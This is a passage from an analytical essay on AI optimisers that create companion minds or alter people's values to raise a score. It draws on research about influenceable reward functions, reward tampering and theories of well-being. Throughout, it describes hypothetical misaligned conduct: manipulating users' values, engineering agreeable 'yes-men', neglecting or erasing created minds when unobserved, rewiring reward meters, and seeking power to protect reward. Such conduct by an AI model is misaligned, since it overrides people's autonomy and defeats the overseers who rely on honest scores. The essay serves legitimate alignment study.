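Not counting the new minds is also dangerous. Suppose the optimiser can raise its net score by 0.1 for each companion it leaves miserable whenever Ann isn't looking, and that Ann never notices. Three miserable companions then give a net score of 6.3, compared with 6 for three contented ones, so the optimiser makes them miserable. It will also erase a companion as soon as Ann loses interest, because keeping it would then only lower the score.

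A third rule would give no credit for a new mind's satisfaction but subtract points for any of its wants that go unmet. A companion who would score 3 adds nothing, so the optimiser has no reason to make a thousand of them. One who would score only 1 subtracts 2, far more than the 0.1 gained by neglecting it, so the optimiser has no reason to neglect it either. Oddly, this rule treats a very good life with one small disappointment as a net loss. The optimiser could also still erase a contented companion unless the rule counted the life it would have gone on to have. But the rule is closer to how many people think about having children, which is that nobody has a duty to produce happy children but anyone who has a child must look after it.

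In "Can't Unbirth a Child" (28 December 2008), Yudkowsky imagines trillions of new AI people who are peaceful, support themselves and can be happy, but care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. Humans would have to either rule them by force or leave nearly all of the galaxy to cheesecake-making. Neither seems acceptable, so Yudkowsky's solution is to avoid the choice by not creating them. As MinibearRex summarised it on LessWrong in 2013, his advice is that anyone with more power than they probably should have ought to avoid acts that can't be undone, including creating a sentient being.

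The argument gives puppets an advantage that the scores don't include, because a designer can give a puppet a mind later but can't take a mind away without ending someone's existence. This is a strong reason to delay creating companions with minds while people understand so little about which computations have them. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because every human birth also irreversibly creates someone, and most people think parents may take that risk. Yudkowsky (2006) had already argued that the comparison with parents fails, because parents add one more member to a familiar species, whereas a programmer who makes a new kind of mind has to get its whole nature right.

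### Minds made to want the job

In "Friendship is Optimal", Butterscotch begins as a character in the game. David defends her from bullies and falls in love with her while he is still human. After he uploads, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own and keeps most of her history but, as TV Tropes reports, rewrites a few parts, including the constant bullying.

If Butterscotch had no mind before the change, the bullying hurt nobody and gave David a chance to be brave. Once she has a mind, the same history would give her painful memories, so CelestAI has a reason to alter it. Butterscotch then has a past she never experienced, and David's fondest memory of her is of a rescue that happened before she had a mind.

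The upgrade is also a clue to what CelestAI's objective measures. David already believed in Butterscotch enough to love her. If only his beliefs counted, giving her a mind would raise the resources required from 0.5 to 1, in the example's units, without improving the result. The upgrade is worthwhile only if David's score depends on her being real, or if her own satisfaction also counts.

Butterscotch presumably wants to be with David, since CelestAI designed her for him. An uploaded person can have any pony in their shard as a partner, and in the shard of Lars, the reluctant executive, mares outnumber stallions by almost a hundred to one. CelestAI can make mares who like this arrangement, so none of them needs to object. A companion who truly enjoys her position is not a problem under any of the three rules for counting new minds.

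Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Steve Petersen has defended the creation of artificial people who want to serve. A companion who loves walking with Ann gets what she wants by doing it. Unlike the lonely man, she had no earlier wants for the optimiser to override, which is an important difference from value manipulation. Nobody can make a mind with no values and let it choose them, and parents also pass on tastes and temperaments without asking.

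Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue against designing such servants. They hold that an AI with the moral standing of a human should have enough self-respect to give its own interests their proper weight, and should be free to examine the values its makers gave it and arrive at different ones. Their objection applies even to a servant who is never dissatisfied. A companion might cheerfully agree to be erased as soon as Ann got tired of her. Her wants are all satisfied, but she doesn't seem to grasp that her life matters as much as Ann's, because her designer made her that way.

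Petersen shows that wanting to serve is not by itself a sign of harm, since some people love looking after others and would resent being told to stop. But he gives too little weight to how that desire is maintained. A human nurse who loves the work can grow tired of it, complain and leave. If the designer has made it impossible for a companion to come to want something else, her contentment is poor evidence that the life is good for her, because she would report the same contentment in almost any life. Allowing her to reconsider would be a better test, and some companions would choose to leave.

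A conscious companion who sincerely wants to please may still not be content. In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", a programmer tells an AI to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions, one of which stops it from wanting to tamper with anyone's mind. The AI concludes that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters them. So it sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates ideal partners for both. The partner it makes for Stephen Grass, a married man, is conscious and five minutes old when they meet. She wants him, feels guilty for being glad that his marriage is over, and is terrified that he will hate her. She also insists that she would never have done what the AI did to anyone, and the AI agrees, because a being who could do it would not suit a human.

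The precaution against altering minds leads the AI to create new ones, about half of them for people who were attached to somebody else. It also brings back the conflict that the companions were supposed to remove. Stephen's companion needs a conscience and feelings of her own to be good company, and these make her care about the wife he has lost. A companion without a conscience or feelings would suit the AI's plans better, but Stephen would have less reason to want her.

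Ann may face the same difficulty. Part of what she wants from a friend may be that the friend could have chosen somebody else. A companion with no real ability to prefer anyone else can't give her that, however sincere its affection. If this is worth one of her three points, and the same is true for Ben and Cat, each created companion adds 2 points and subtracts 1. Three companions then give a net score of 3 when only the people count, less than the 5 from pairing off two of the people. The optimiser could give the companions the freedom to leave, but then some of them might, and Ann would again have to hope that somebody she likes will like her too.

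## When changing people's values scores higher than serving them

A companion created for Ann needs resources every weekend, and if it is free enough to be good company, it may come to prefer somebody else. Changing Ann herself might take resources only once. The optimiser will change her if that raises the score, which depends on whether the ratings come from Ann as she was before the change or as she is after it.

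### Two formulas

Divide time into *T* periods, numbered from 0 to *T* − 1. Write *x*ₜ for what happens in period *t*, and θₜ (theta) for everything about a person that affects how they rate it, including their values, beliefs and moods. *R*(*x*, θ) is the rating that a person in condition θ gives to *x*. The current-values objective is the sum over all periods

Σ *R*(*x*ₜ, θₜ),

and the original-values objective is

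Σ *R*(*x*ₜ, θ₀).

When there are several people, the optimiser adds up everyone's totals and subtracts the resources it uses. The formulas differ by one subscript, but the first is the only one in which an action that changes θ also changes the later ratings.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study both objectives in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, calling them "real-time reward" and "initial reward". They start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over time. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives every step a number. Their version, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has a separate reward function for each θ, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world.

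In the ordinary model, "maximise total reward" is a complete instruction, but in the new one somebody must also decide which θ rates which step. The decision makes no difference if one course of action is best according to every θ the person could come to have. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case *normatively ambiguous*. Treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that depends on it doesn't avoid this decision. The most natural such function gives the current-values objective, and any other requires the same decision.

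Engineers can end up with one of these formulas because of how they collect ratings. A video recommender learns from clicks, and each click reflects what the viewer wants that day. Training it to maximise clicks over many months in effect gives it a current-values objective. If engineers instead record what a user wants at the start and train a chatbot against that fixed record in long simulated conversations, the chatbot has something close to an original-values objective.

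### Ann, Ben and Cat over time

Suppose Ann walks with Ben while Cat stays at home, for a total score of 5. The optimiser could alter Ben so that he prefers Ann to Cat, and alter Cat so that she enjoys a weekend at home as much as she would enjoy a walk with Ann. Suppose each alteration subtracts 4 from the score once. All three then score 3 per period by the values they then hold, so the total over *T* periods is 9*T* − 8. The other options have no one-off deduction, and the table uses their net scores per period from the earlier comparisons.

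| Option | Total | *T* = 1 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 6 | *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | 5*T* | 5 | 15 | 30 | 100 |
| Three puppets, scored by belief | 7.5*T* | 7.5 | 22.5 | 45 | 150 |
| Three created minds, not counted | 6*T* | 6 | 18 | 36 | 120 |
| Three created minds, counted | 15*T* | 15 | 45 | 90 | 300 |
| Altering Ben and Cat, current values | 9*T* − 8 | 1 | 19 | 46 | 172 |
| Altering Ben and Cat, original values | 5*T* − 8 | −3 | 7 | 22 | 92 |

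Under the current-values objective, alteration ties with grouping after two periods and scores higher from then on. From the third period it also beats creating minds that don't count toward the total, and from the sixth it beats puppets. It never beats creating minds that do count, because three more satisfied beings add more to the total than any change to the original three can.

Under the original-values objective, alteration always scores 8 less than grouping. The original Ben still rates a walk with Ann at 2, and the original Cat still rates an empty weekend at 0, so the optimiser incurs the penalty for two alterations and gains nothing.

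Alteration becomes more attractive when the objective scores what is true instead of what people believe. Puppets then score only 1.5 a period, and alteration outscores them from the second period. The altered Cat knows that she is alone and likes it, so a rule against false friends doesn't reduce her score.

The optimiser can alter one person and not the other. If grouping is the only alternative, altering Cat adds 3 a period and breaks even by the second period, while altering Ben adds only 1 and takes until the fifth. An optimiser that looks three periods ahead would therefore alter Cat and leave Ben alone. If puppets are available and the objective scores belief, the optimiser starts with Ben instead. Cat can have a puppet worth 2.5 after upkeep, and altering her adds only 0.5 to that, which takes more than eight periods to break even. The puppet protects Cat from being altered for a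 while, even if she would resent it if she knew what it was.

Having more real people also protects her. In the town with a double of each person, grouping gave three people their first choice and three their second. Altering the three who got their second choice lowers the score by 12 and then adds 3 a period, so the total is higher only from the fifth period. Nobody in that town is like Cat, whose only loss from being altered would be the wish for company.

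### How far ahead the optimiser looks

Write *d* for the amount that a change adds in each period compared with the best alternative, and *K* for its one-off cost. As before, the change pays when *dT* > *K* if every period counts equally. Many agents instead discount the future. They multiply the value of each period by a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every period they have to wait, so that a gain two periods away counts for γ² of its size. A permanent gain of *d* is then worth *d* + *d*γ + *d*γ² + …, which adds up to *d*/(1 − γ), and the change pays when

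*d*/(1 − γ) > *K*.

Compared with grouping, altering both Ben and Cat has *d* = 4 and *K* = 8, so it scores higher if γ is above 0.5. Compared with puppets, *d* is only 1.5, so γ has to be above 0.8125. At γ = 0.8, the yearly advantage over puppets adds up to only 7.5 after discounting, which is less than *K*, even if Ann, Ben and Cat live for ever. So a positive yearly advantage guarantees that altering people scores higher over a long enough horizon only if the optimiser doesn't discount.

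Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about undiscounted horizons that covers more complicated cases. It assumes that the person has two possible conditions, that nothing happens by chance, and that a certain action moves the person permanently from the first condition to the second. If the best long-run average rating the AI can achieve is higher after the change than without it, then for a sufficiently long horizon every optimal plan under the current-values objective includes the change. The reason is the same as in the example. The AI can lose only a limited amount during the fixed number of steps it needs to bring about the change, whereas the later advantage keeps growing with time.

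A short planning horizon weakens the incentive to change people's values, partly because later gains have too little time to make up for the initial loss. It can also rule out slow methods altogether. If talking Cat out of wanting friends takes ten weeks of conversation, an AI that plans only five weeks ahead during training can't carry out the plan and discover that it works.

But some forms of influence raise an AI's score only over short horizons. Clickbait gets a reader to click today but makes them trust the site less tomorrow. An AI that optimises only one step ahead serves clickbait, while one that optimises over a longer horizon may avoid it because the lost trust outweighs the extra click. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They also point out that longer horizons could make it worthwhile for the AI to encourage addiction,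 which takes longer to build up.

The incentive to influence someone can appear as the horizon gets longer and then disappear again. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the person alone yields 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then yields 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero as the effect fades. Over five steps, influence yields a total of 4 and inaction 5. Over six, influence yields 10 and inaction 6, and influence stays ahead up to a horizon of fifteen steps. Over sixteen, influence yields 15 and inaction 16. So a designer who tests an AI at two horizons and finds no incentive at either can't conclude that there is none in between.

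It may also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time by predicting how long the viewer will watch during the whole session, and its designers repeatedly retrain it on what viewers did. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the behaviour of an agent that plans the entire session. Real predictions are less accurate and real viewers keep changing, so the convergence may be weak in practice. Still, the relevant horizon is the period over which viewing is measured, and this may extend well beyond the single choice the software seems to make.

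### Eight objectives and the people they fail

Since no horizon is safe in every case, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on a set of toy cases. In one, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories, and an AI can either leave him alone or show him material that makes him a believer. He now rates being left alone at 10 and the material at −100. As a believer, he would rate the material at 100 and being left alone at −100. The current-values objective adds up Bob's ratings at each step, using the values he holds at that step. Showing him the material therefore totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, while leaving him alone totals 10, 20 and 30. With a horizon of three or more steps, an AI maximising this objective makes Bob a believer.

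Derek, in a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He won't act on this unless the AI encourages him, and if he becomes a poet, he will hate it. The third person reads a site that can offer her either news or clickbait.

| Objective | Who rates each step | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News until the last step, then clickbait |
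| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the AI must leave their natural development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
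| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no later steps counted | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | The version of the person that the designer considers right | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The final-reward objective gives the AI even more freedom than the current-values objective. Bob's initial dislike of the material lowers the AI's score under the current-values objective, but under final reward the converted Bob rates the whole history, including his own conversion. Influencing him then raises the AI's score even with a horizon of one step. The objective is based on the idea that people often judge a period of their lives best in retrospect, which is reasonable when nobody has interfered with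 their judgment.

The natural-shifts objective uses the values the person would have come to hold if the AI had done nothing. This lets people mature, but only as far as they would have on their own. It doesn't help Derek. Without the AI he would go on wanting to be a poet, and the ratings he would give while wanting that still favour pushing him into it.

ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which means that every version of the person the AI could bring about considers the AI's plan at least as good as inaction. Among the plans that pass this test, the AI chooses one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other passing plan is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. Unlike adding up ratings, this doesn't require comparing how strongly different versions feel.

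The two objectives that avoid all the bad results in the table do so by leaving everything as it was. In another toy case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the AI to nudge her at those times, even though she will object. Under both cautious objectives, the AI doesn't nudge her and she stays on the sofa.

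Diana's case uses the same numbers as Bob's. Tired Diana rates inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100, and energised Diana rates them at −100 and 100. Yet most people would feel differently about the two cases. An objective that depends only on the ratings and how they change must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it either changes Bob's values or fails to help Diana. A designer could avoid this by adding information about how each change comes about, or about which version of the person deserves more authority, but that means making the moral judgement the formula was supposed to replace.

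Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing harmful influence or are too cautious to be much use. Designers have to either let the AI help only where every version of a person agrees, which favours inaction, or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. The evidence is a handful of cases with numbers that the researchers picked, so it shows that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Sometimes a cautious objective still lets the AI help. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the AI to encourage either career.

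But agreement like Taylor's probably becomes rarer as the AI becomes more capable. An AI that could turn Taylor into almost anyone could create a Taylor who loves being stuck, and under ParetoUD that possible person would have a veto. The more ways an AI can change people, the less this rule lets it do. Limiting the veto to reasonable versions of Taylor would help, but the designer would have to say which versions are reasonable.

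### When original values still reward manipulation

An objective based on people's original values doesn't reward making them easier to please, but it can still reward changing them if the change helps bring about what they originally wanted. In a toy example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two, which is perfect by his original standard. By his new standard he is failing and frightened, and he rates his life at −5, compared with −1 before the AI intervened.

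So far the optimiser has kept Ann and Ben together, by force if necessary. Suppose instead that people may leave whenever they like, so the three keep changing partners, with one break-up in each period. If each break-up lowers the total by 1, grouping yields 4 a period instead of 5. The optimiser could alter Cat so that she prefers to stay at home, at a one-time deduction of 4. Ben would still rather walk with her, but she would turn him down, so he would stay with Ann. By everyone's original values, the total over *T* periods would be 5*T* − 4, compared with 4*T* if Cat is left alone. The two totals are equal after four periods, and altering Cat scores higher from the fifth.

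Cat's new contentment adds nothing to this score. The original Cat rates every weekend at home at 0, and in the unaltered town she would have had company in two periods out of three. But her refusals spare the other two a break-up, which outweighs her loss in the score. An objective chosen to protect people's original values has therefore given the optimiser a reason to override Cat's.

Creating a companion for Cat would remove this reason. It would keep Ann and Ben together just as well, for a net total of 7 a period, without altering anyone. The result also depends on whether and how the original Cat objects to the alteration itself. If she would hate the day of the treatment, and this subtracts another 2 once, the alteration doesn't come out ahead until the seventh period. If she would hate living as an altered person, and this subtracts 1 in every period, it never comes out ahead. A long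 horizon outweighs any one-time objection, as it outweighed Bob's −100, but it doesn't outweigh one that recurs.

An optimiser that uses people's original values can also block changes they would welcome. If Ann, Ben and Cat came to enjoy walking as a three, their outings would be worth 6 by their current values but only 3 by their original ones. That is less than the value of a pair with the third person at home, so the optimiser would have a reason to break up the trio or stop it from forming. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI starts and later recovers by chance, an optimiser using his original values will convert him back.

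### Which values the optimiser would choose

A current-values objective has a separate scoring rule for each set of values a person might hold. The optimiser would therefore steer people towards the values it can most easily satisfy, because the rule for those values lets it score the most. One result might be an *engineered fanatic*, a person devoted to a single thing that is easy to provide. Cat could become a fanatic for solitude, or for counting the tiles on her kitchen floor.

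The other likely result is a *yes-man*, who has no fixed devotion and agrees to whatever the AI suggests. A yes-man may be worth more to the optimiser than a fanatic when circumstances change, provided that one is no harder to make than the other. Suppose Ann moves away and Ben needs somebody to walk with. If Cat loves only solitude, she won't want to go with him. If she approves of every suggestion, she will walk with Ben this year and happily stay at home the next, and the optimiser never has to alter her again.

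Fanatics would be easier to detect than yes-men. If tiny changes in how the designers wrote the objective would have made Cat love gardening instead of solitude, then her new values evidently come from the objective and not from her. A designer might therefore test for manipulation by checking whether people's final values depend closely on such details. This test would not detect a yes-man, because almost any objective that rewards satisfying people also rewards making them satisfied with anything. The designer could keep varying the details and still get the same agreeable Cat.

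The choice of fanatic also depends on the scale on which the objective measures each set of values, which ought not to matter. If a person's values can't change, adding 20 to all her ratings or doubling them doesn't affect which option is best for her. But once an AI can change her values, making the same adjustment to her ratings under one set of values can change which set scores highest.

One case that Carroll and colleagues construct involves a person with two possible conditions. In the first, she rates the AI's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. In the second, she rates them at 25 and 20. She would rather the AI left her alone in both conditions, but influence moves her to the second, where both ratings are higher. If she starts in the first condition with two periods to go, leaving her alone twice scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her once and then leaving her alone scores 0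 + 25 = 25. Subtracting 20 from both ratings in the second condition removes the incentive to influence her without changing which action she prefers.

A defender of current values could reply that people in the second condition may really be happier by those 20 points, whatever they say about the AI, and that it would be strange to ignore that. This may well be true of some changes, such as the lifting of a depression. But the argument requires a way to compare how strongly two versions of a person feel, and ratings alone don't provide one. Asking each version to report the strength of its feelings doesn't work either, because the unconverted Bob could always report a larger loss to stop the conversion, the converted Bob could answer with a larger gain, and neither would have a reason to stop.

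The result for Ann, Ben and Cat relies on the same kind of comparison. After Cat is altered, her weekend at home counts for 3 only because the example puts it on the same scale as her old walks with Ann. If solitude counted for at most 1, altering Ben and Cat would yield 7*T* − 8, which beats grouping only from the fifth period and never beats puppets. If it counted for 6, the total would be 12*T* − 8, which beats both from the second period. Whoever sets the scale therefore decides what happens to Cat, possibly without meaning to.

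### Values that resist change

The figure of 4 for an alteration is also invented, and there is reason to think the real figure would be higher for some changes than for others. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research in psychology and economics and divide what people want into four layers. Short-term wants shift with hunger, stress and context. People readily swap one means to a goal for another, but their sense of who they are, and the commitments that go with it, lasts longer. The fourth layer, abstract values such as security and benevolence, is relatively persistent. People still change at every layer, and many care more about close relationships as they grow older.

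An optimiser would presumably begin with the layers that are easiest to change. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Ben already likes walking with Ann almost as much as walking with Cat, so if the AI arranges for him to choose Ann a few times, he may come to prefer her without further intervention. Making Cat love solitude is a much larger change. Suppose that altering Ben takes 1 point off the AI's score and altering Cat takes off 10. Changing Ben then scores higher than grouping from the second period, and changing Cat does so from the fourth, which reverses the original order. The optimiser would start with Ben, whose change looks more like ordinary life, and an observer might not recognise it as manipulation.

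People's values also fit together and suit the lives they lead. Cat's wish for company gets her out of the house, brings her news of the town and means somebody will notice if she falls ill. A wish like that is hard to remove without damaging other things she needs. If the side effects subtract 1 in every period, altering Ben and Cat yields 8*T* − 8. Altering them still beats grouping from the third period, but it doesn't beat puppets until the seventeenth, rather than the sixth. If the side effects subtract 1.5 or more in every period, it never beats puppets.

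This is a serious objection to the idea that an AI could simply edit people into contentment, but it is much stronger while people still have to look after themselves. An AI that brings Cat her food, her news and her doctor already provides most of what her wish for company used to help her get, so removing the wish would do less harm. Under a current-values objective, the AI could also alter her so that she doesn't mind the side effects, although every further alteration takes more effort and might do damage of its own.

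Changes may also wear off. Suppose an alteration has a probability *f* of failing in each period, after which the person is as before. It then lasts 1/*f* periods on average, and without discounting it scores higher than serving the person when *d*/*f* > *K*. If the alterations to Ben and Cat fail together, they must last more than 5⅓ periods on average to score higher than puppets. Repeating the treatment whenever it fails doesn't alter this condition, because every repetition has the same *K* and the same expected gain as the first. So the optimiser would look for values that are easy to install and hard to lose. These requirements partly conflict, because the values that are easiest to shift may also be the easiest for somebody else to shift back. A value that the person's friends, habits and self-image all support would last longer, so the optimiser has a reason to change those as well.

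### Changing the person or changing the score

Value manipulation is easy to confuse with *reward tampering*, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that gives it its reward. Suppose the optimiser's reward is the reading on a meter that measures how satisfied Ann, Ben and Cat are. It could manipulate Cat's values until she enjoys her empty weekends, and the meter would correctly show 3 for her. If it tampered with its reward instead, it would leave her lonely and rewire the meter to give a false reading.

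The two problems therefore need different remedies. A tamper-proof meter would prevent the tampering, but it would still reward the AI for changing people's values. Scoring the AI by people's original values would usually remove that reward, but it relies on a record of those values, and an AI that pursues only its reward could tamper with that record too.

The distinction becomes less clear when the reward comes from what people say. If Cat reports her own satisfaction every Sunday, the AI could make her content, trick her into thinking that Ben is about to call, or frighten her into giving a high number. All of these raise the reward by acting on Cat rather than on the machinery, but only the first necessarily changes what she values, and the last leaves her as lonely as before. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly enough to include beliefs and emotions as well as values, because the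 methods for learning people's preferences can't reliably separate them. This is reasonable for a model of what an AI learns from feedback, but it means that some of what they call influence on the reward function is deception rather than value manipulation.

An AI that could rewire the meter would have little reason to change Cat's values. Changing them raises her score to 3 at most, whereas a rewired meter can show any number it can display. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if the AI can carry it out. The efficiency argument for value manipulation therefore applies mainly to an optimiser whose objective is people's satisfaction itself, or to one that can't tamper with its own reward.

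An optimiser that alters Cat has a score that still depends on her being alive and satisfied, whereas one that has seized its own reward needs only to keep that reward coming. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the second kind would have an incentive to gain power and resources to protect its reward, and Cat would affect that effort only if she could get in the way.

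## Whether satisfying an installed value benefits the person

After the optimiser alters Cat, each weekend she spends alone scores 3, the same as a walk with Ann would have scored before. By the efficiency argument, that 3 is a success, but whether it is good for Cat depends on what *well-being* is, that is, what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, sorts theories of well-being into three kinds. On *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it is happy, and on *desire theories*, to the extent that the person gets what they want. On *objective list theories*, some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

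### Contentment and the experience machine

Hedonism is the theory most favourable to changing people. On this view, if Cat enjoys her weekends more after the alteration than the optimiser could have made her enjoy them without it, the alteration was good for her, and it doesn't matter that she used to want company.

Parfit describes a form of hedonism, *preference-hedonism*, that ranks experiences by how much the person wants them while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. Preference-hedonism implies that thinking clearly was the better state for him, but only because he preferred it. An optimiser could give him the euphoria together with a preference for it, and preference-hedonism would then rank the euphoria higher.

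The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an *experience machine*, which simulates any experiences a person wants. Most people feel that plugging in would not be good for them, even though it would be very pleasant. Later experiments suggest that part of this reluctance is attachment to a familiar life. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, and many chose to stay. Dan Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and they were much less opposed to the machine.

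If people tend to favour whatever life they already have, Cat's refusal to be changed is only weak evidence that the change would be bad for her, and her later refusal to be changed back is only weak evidence that it was good for her.

The experience machine is also a poor match for Cat's case because its user has false beliefs, while Cat knows that she is alone. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, considers a pill that replaces a man's attachments and raises every general measure of how well his life seems to him to be going, but leaves his beliefs accurate. Someone who rejects Nozick's machine only because it deceives people would have no reason to object to this pill.

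Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, imagines an extreme case, a device that uses minor brain surgery to make a person want everything that actually happens. Its users are never frustrated, but they sink into lethargy because they never want anything to be different. A desire theorist can object to the experience machine because it only simulates the real friends and achievements that people want. This objection doesn't apply to the desire machine, which actually satisfies its users' desires. Hedonism and the simplest desire theories therefore both imply that people should use it, and Forrester takes this as a reason to revise those theories.

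### The morning injection

Parfit described a smaller version of the problem. Somebody injects you with an addictive drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You have ample supplies, so you can always satisfy the desire at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, although the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. The rest of your day goes on as before.

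You would probably rather not be an addict, and would go on regretting that you became one. But this regret may be much weaker than the desire for the drug you feel each morning. Suppose, in invented units, that satisfying the morning desire counts for 5 each day and the frustrated wish to be free of the drug counts for −1. On a *summative* theory, which adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, you gain 4 points a day, or 1,460 a year. The theory therefore implies that the person who injected you benefited you greatly by making you an addict.

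Parfit finds this conclusion implausible. He considers revising the theory to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but this would also exclude the desire to escape from great pain. People in agony would certainly prefer not to have that desire, so the revised theory would imply that agony isn't bad for them.

His answer is to count only *global preferences*, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, once addicted, you would prefer to stop. These preferences already reflect the morning desires, so counting those desires separately would count them twice.

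Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, defends adding up satisfied desires. He finds the idea of a global preference unclear, since an addict could also consider each morning's injection as a whole. He also doubts that the case is possible as described. On Parfit's account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. The addict wants the injection while having it, so it should be pleasant. The "addiction" then looks much like a daily cup of coffee that somebody loves and never runs out of, and the wish to be free of it resembles the guilt that a severe religious upbringing can attach to innocent pleasures.

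Another defence of the summative theory draws on Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, which distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to try to get it, and counts only genuine attraction. On this view, if the addict reaches for the syringe each morning without finding the injection appealing, getting it adds nothing to their well-being. If they do find it appealing, it is less obvious that the arrangement is bad for them.

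These replies work fairly well for a harmless extra craving like the addict's, which leaves the rest of the person's life unchanged. They do less to justify what the optimiser did to Cat, because she lost one of the main things she cared about. But under a summative theory this loss matters only if it leaves her with fewer satisfied desires or more frustrated ones, and an optimiser can prevent both.

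Parfit has another objection to adding up that matters for long horizons. He compares fifty excellent years, full of love and achievement, with an endless, drab life that is barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures each day. On a summative theory, the drab life is better if it lasts long enough, but Parfit disagrees. Heathwood replies that a life twice as long and 95% as good at each moment seems better than the original, and so does each further doubling. After thirteen doublings, the fifty years have become about 410,000, each roughly half as good as at the start. Further doublings eventually lead to the drab life, so if each step is an improvement, the drab life must be better than the excellent one.

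If Heathwood is right, an optimiser that keeps Cat mildly pleased with her kitchen for long enough gives her a better life than fifty years with dear friends would. Each step of the argument is hard to reject, but many people will find it easier to believe that one step is mistaken than to accept this conclusion.

### When the optimiser changes the global preference too

Judged by global preferences, satisfying the craving clearly doesn't benefit the addict, who objects to the addiction both before and after the injection. But an optimiser that can install a craving can presumably also make the addict glad to have it, which would remove the later objection.

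The conclusion then depends on how the theory treats a person whose preferences depend on which life they get. Parfit discusses a small case. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he will be glad of whichever he chooses. He says that if he would be only mildly glad about the party but very glad about the play, the play gives him the better evening. This seems sensible, but by the same reasoning an optimiser could easily make solitude the better life for Cat, by making her gladder about it than she would ever have been about her friends.

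Heathwood accepts a similar result. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to them now. They may never see their old friends and family again. A pill will gradually make them want the new life and stop missing the old one, and more of their desires will then be satisfied than if they had refused. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for them, because each life should be judged by the desires the person has while living it. He adds that he wouldn't choose it himself and that refusing doesn't seem irrational.

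Heathwood can hold both views because he separates what is best for a person from what it is rational for them to choose. An optimiser instructed only to do what is best for people would act on the first view and ignore the second, so it would give everyone the pill.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, discusses a case that Dale Dorsey adapted from Richard Arneson. An athlete with Olympic ambitions and mixed prospects could take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he will easily manage. Dorsey calls this outcome a "terrible tragedy" but grants that the pill would raise the athlete's well-being. Dietz replies that anyone who finds it a tragedy must already think that the pill makes the athlete worse off.

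As Forrester points out, almost any change looks like a loss when judged by the preferences a person had beforehand, because someone who stops wanting a thing also stops trying to get it. By that standard, growing up would be a mistake for a child who wants to be an astronaut and becomes an adult who doesn't. Judging changes by the later preferences has the same flaw as the current-values objective, which favours whatever is easiest to satisfy. The easiest desire to satisfy is a desire for what is already happening, so this reasoning leads to the desire machine.

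Forrester also considers a compromise in which a person's desires should change only by small steps that make them more consistent with each other. This would rule out the desire machine, but also many ordinary changes in desire, since an adult's desires are hardly a more consistent version of a five-year-old's. A person who wants nothing also has perfectly consistent desires. Even if the compromise showed that nobody should enter the machine, it would not show that those inside are worse off.

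### Fehige and the red tree

Satisfying a new desire may not be a gain at all. Christoph Fehige asks whether anyone would do Kate a favour by painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her want it to be red. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, called *antifrustrationism*, an unsatisfied desire makes a person worse off, and satisfying it only removes that harm.

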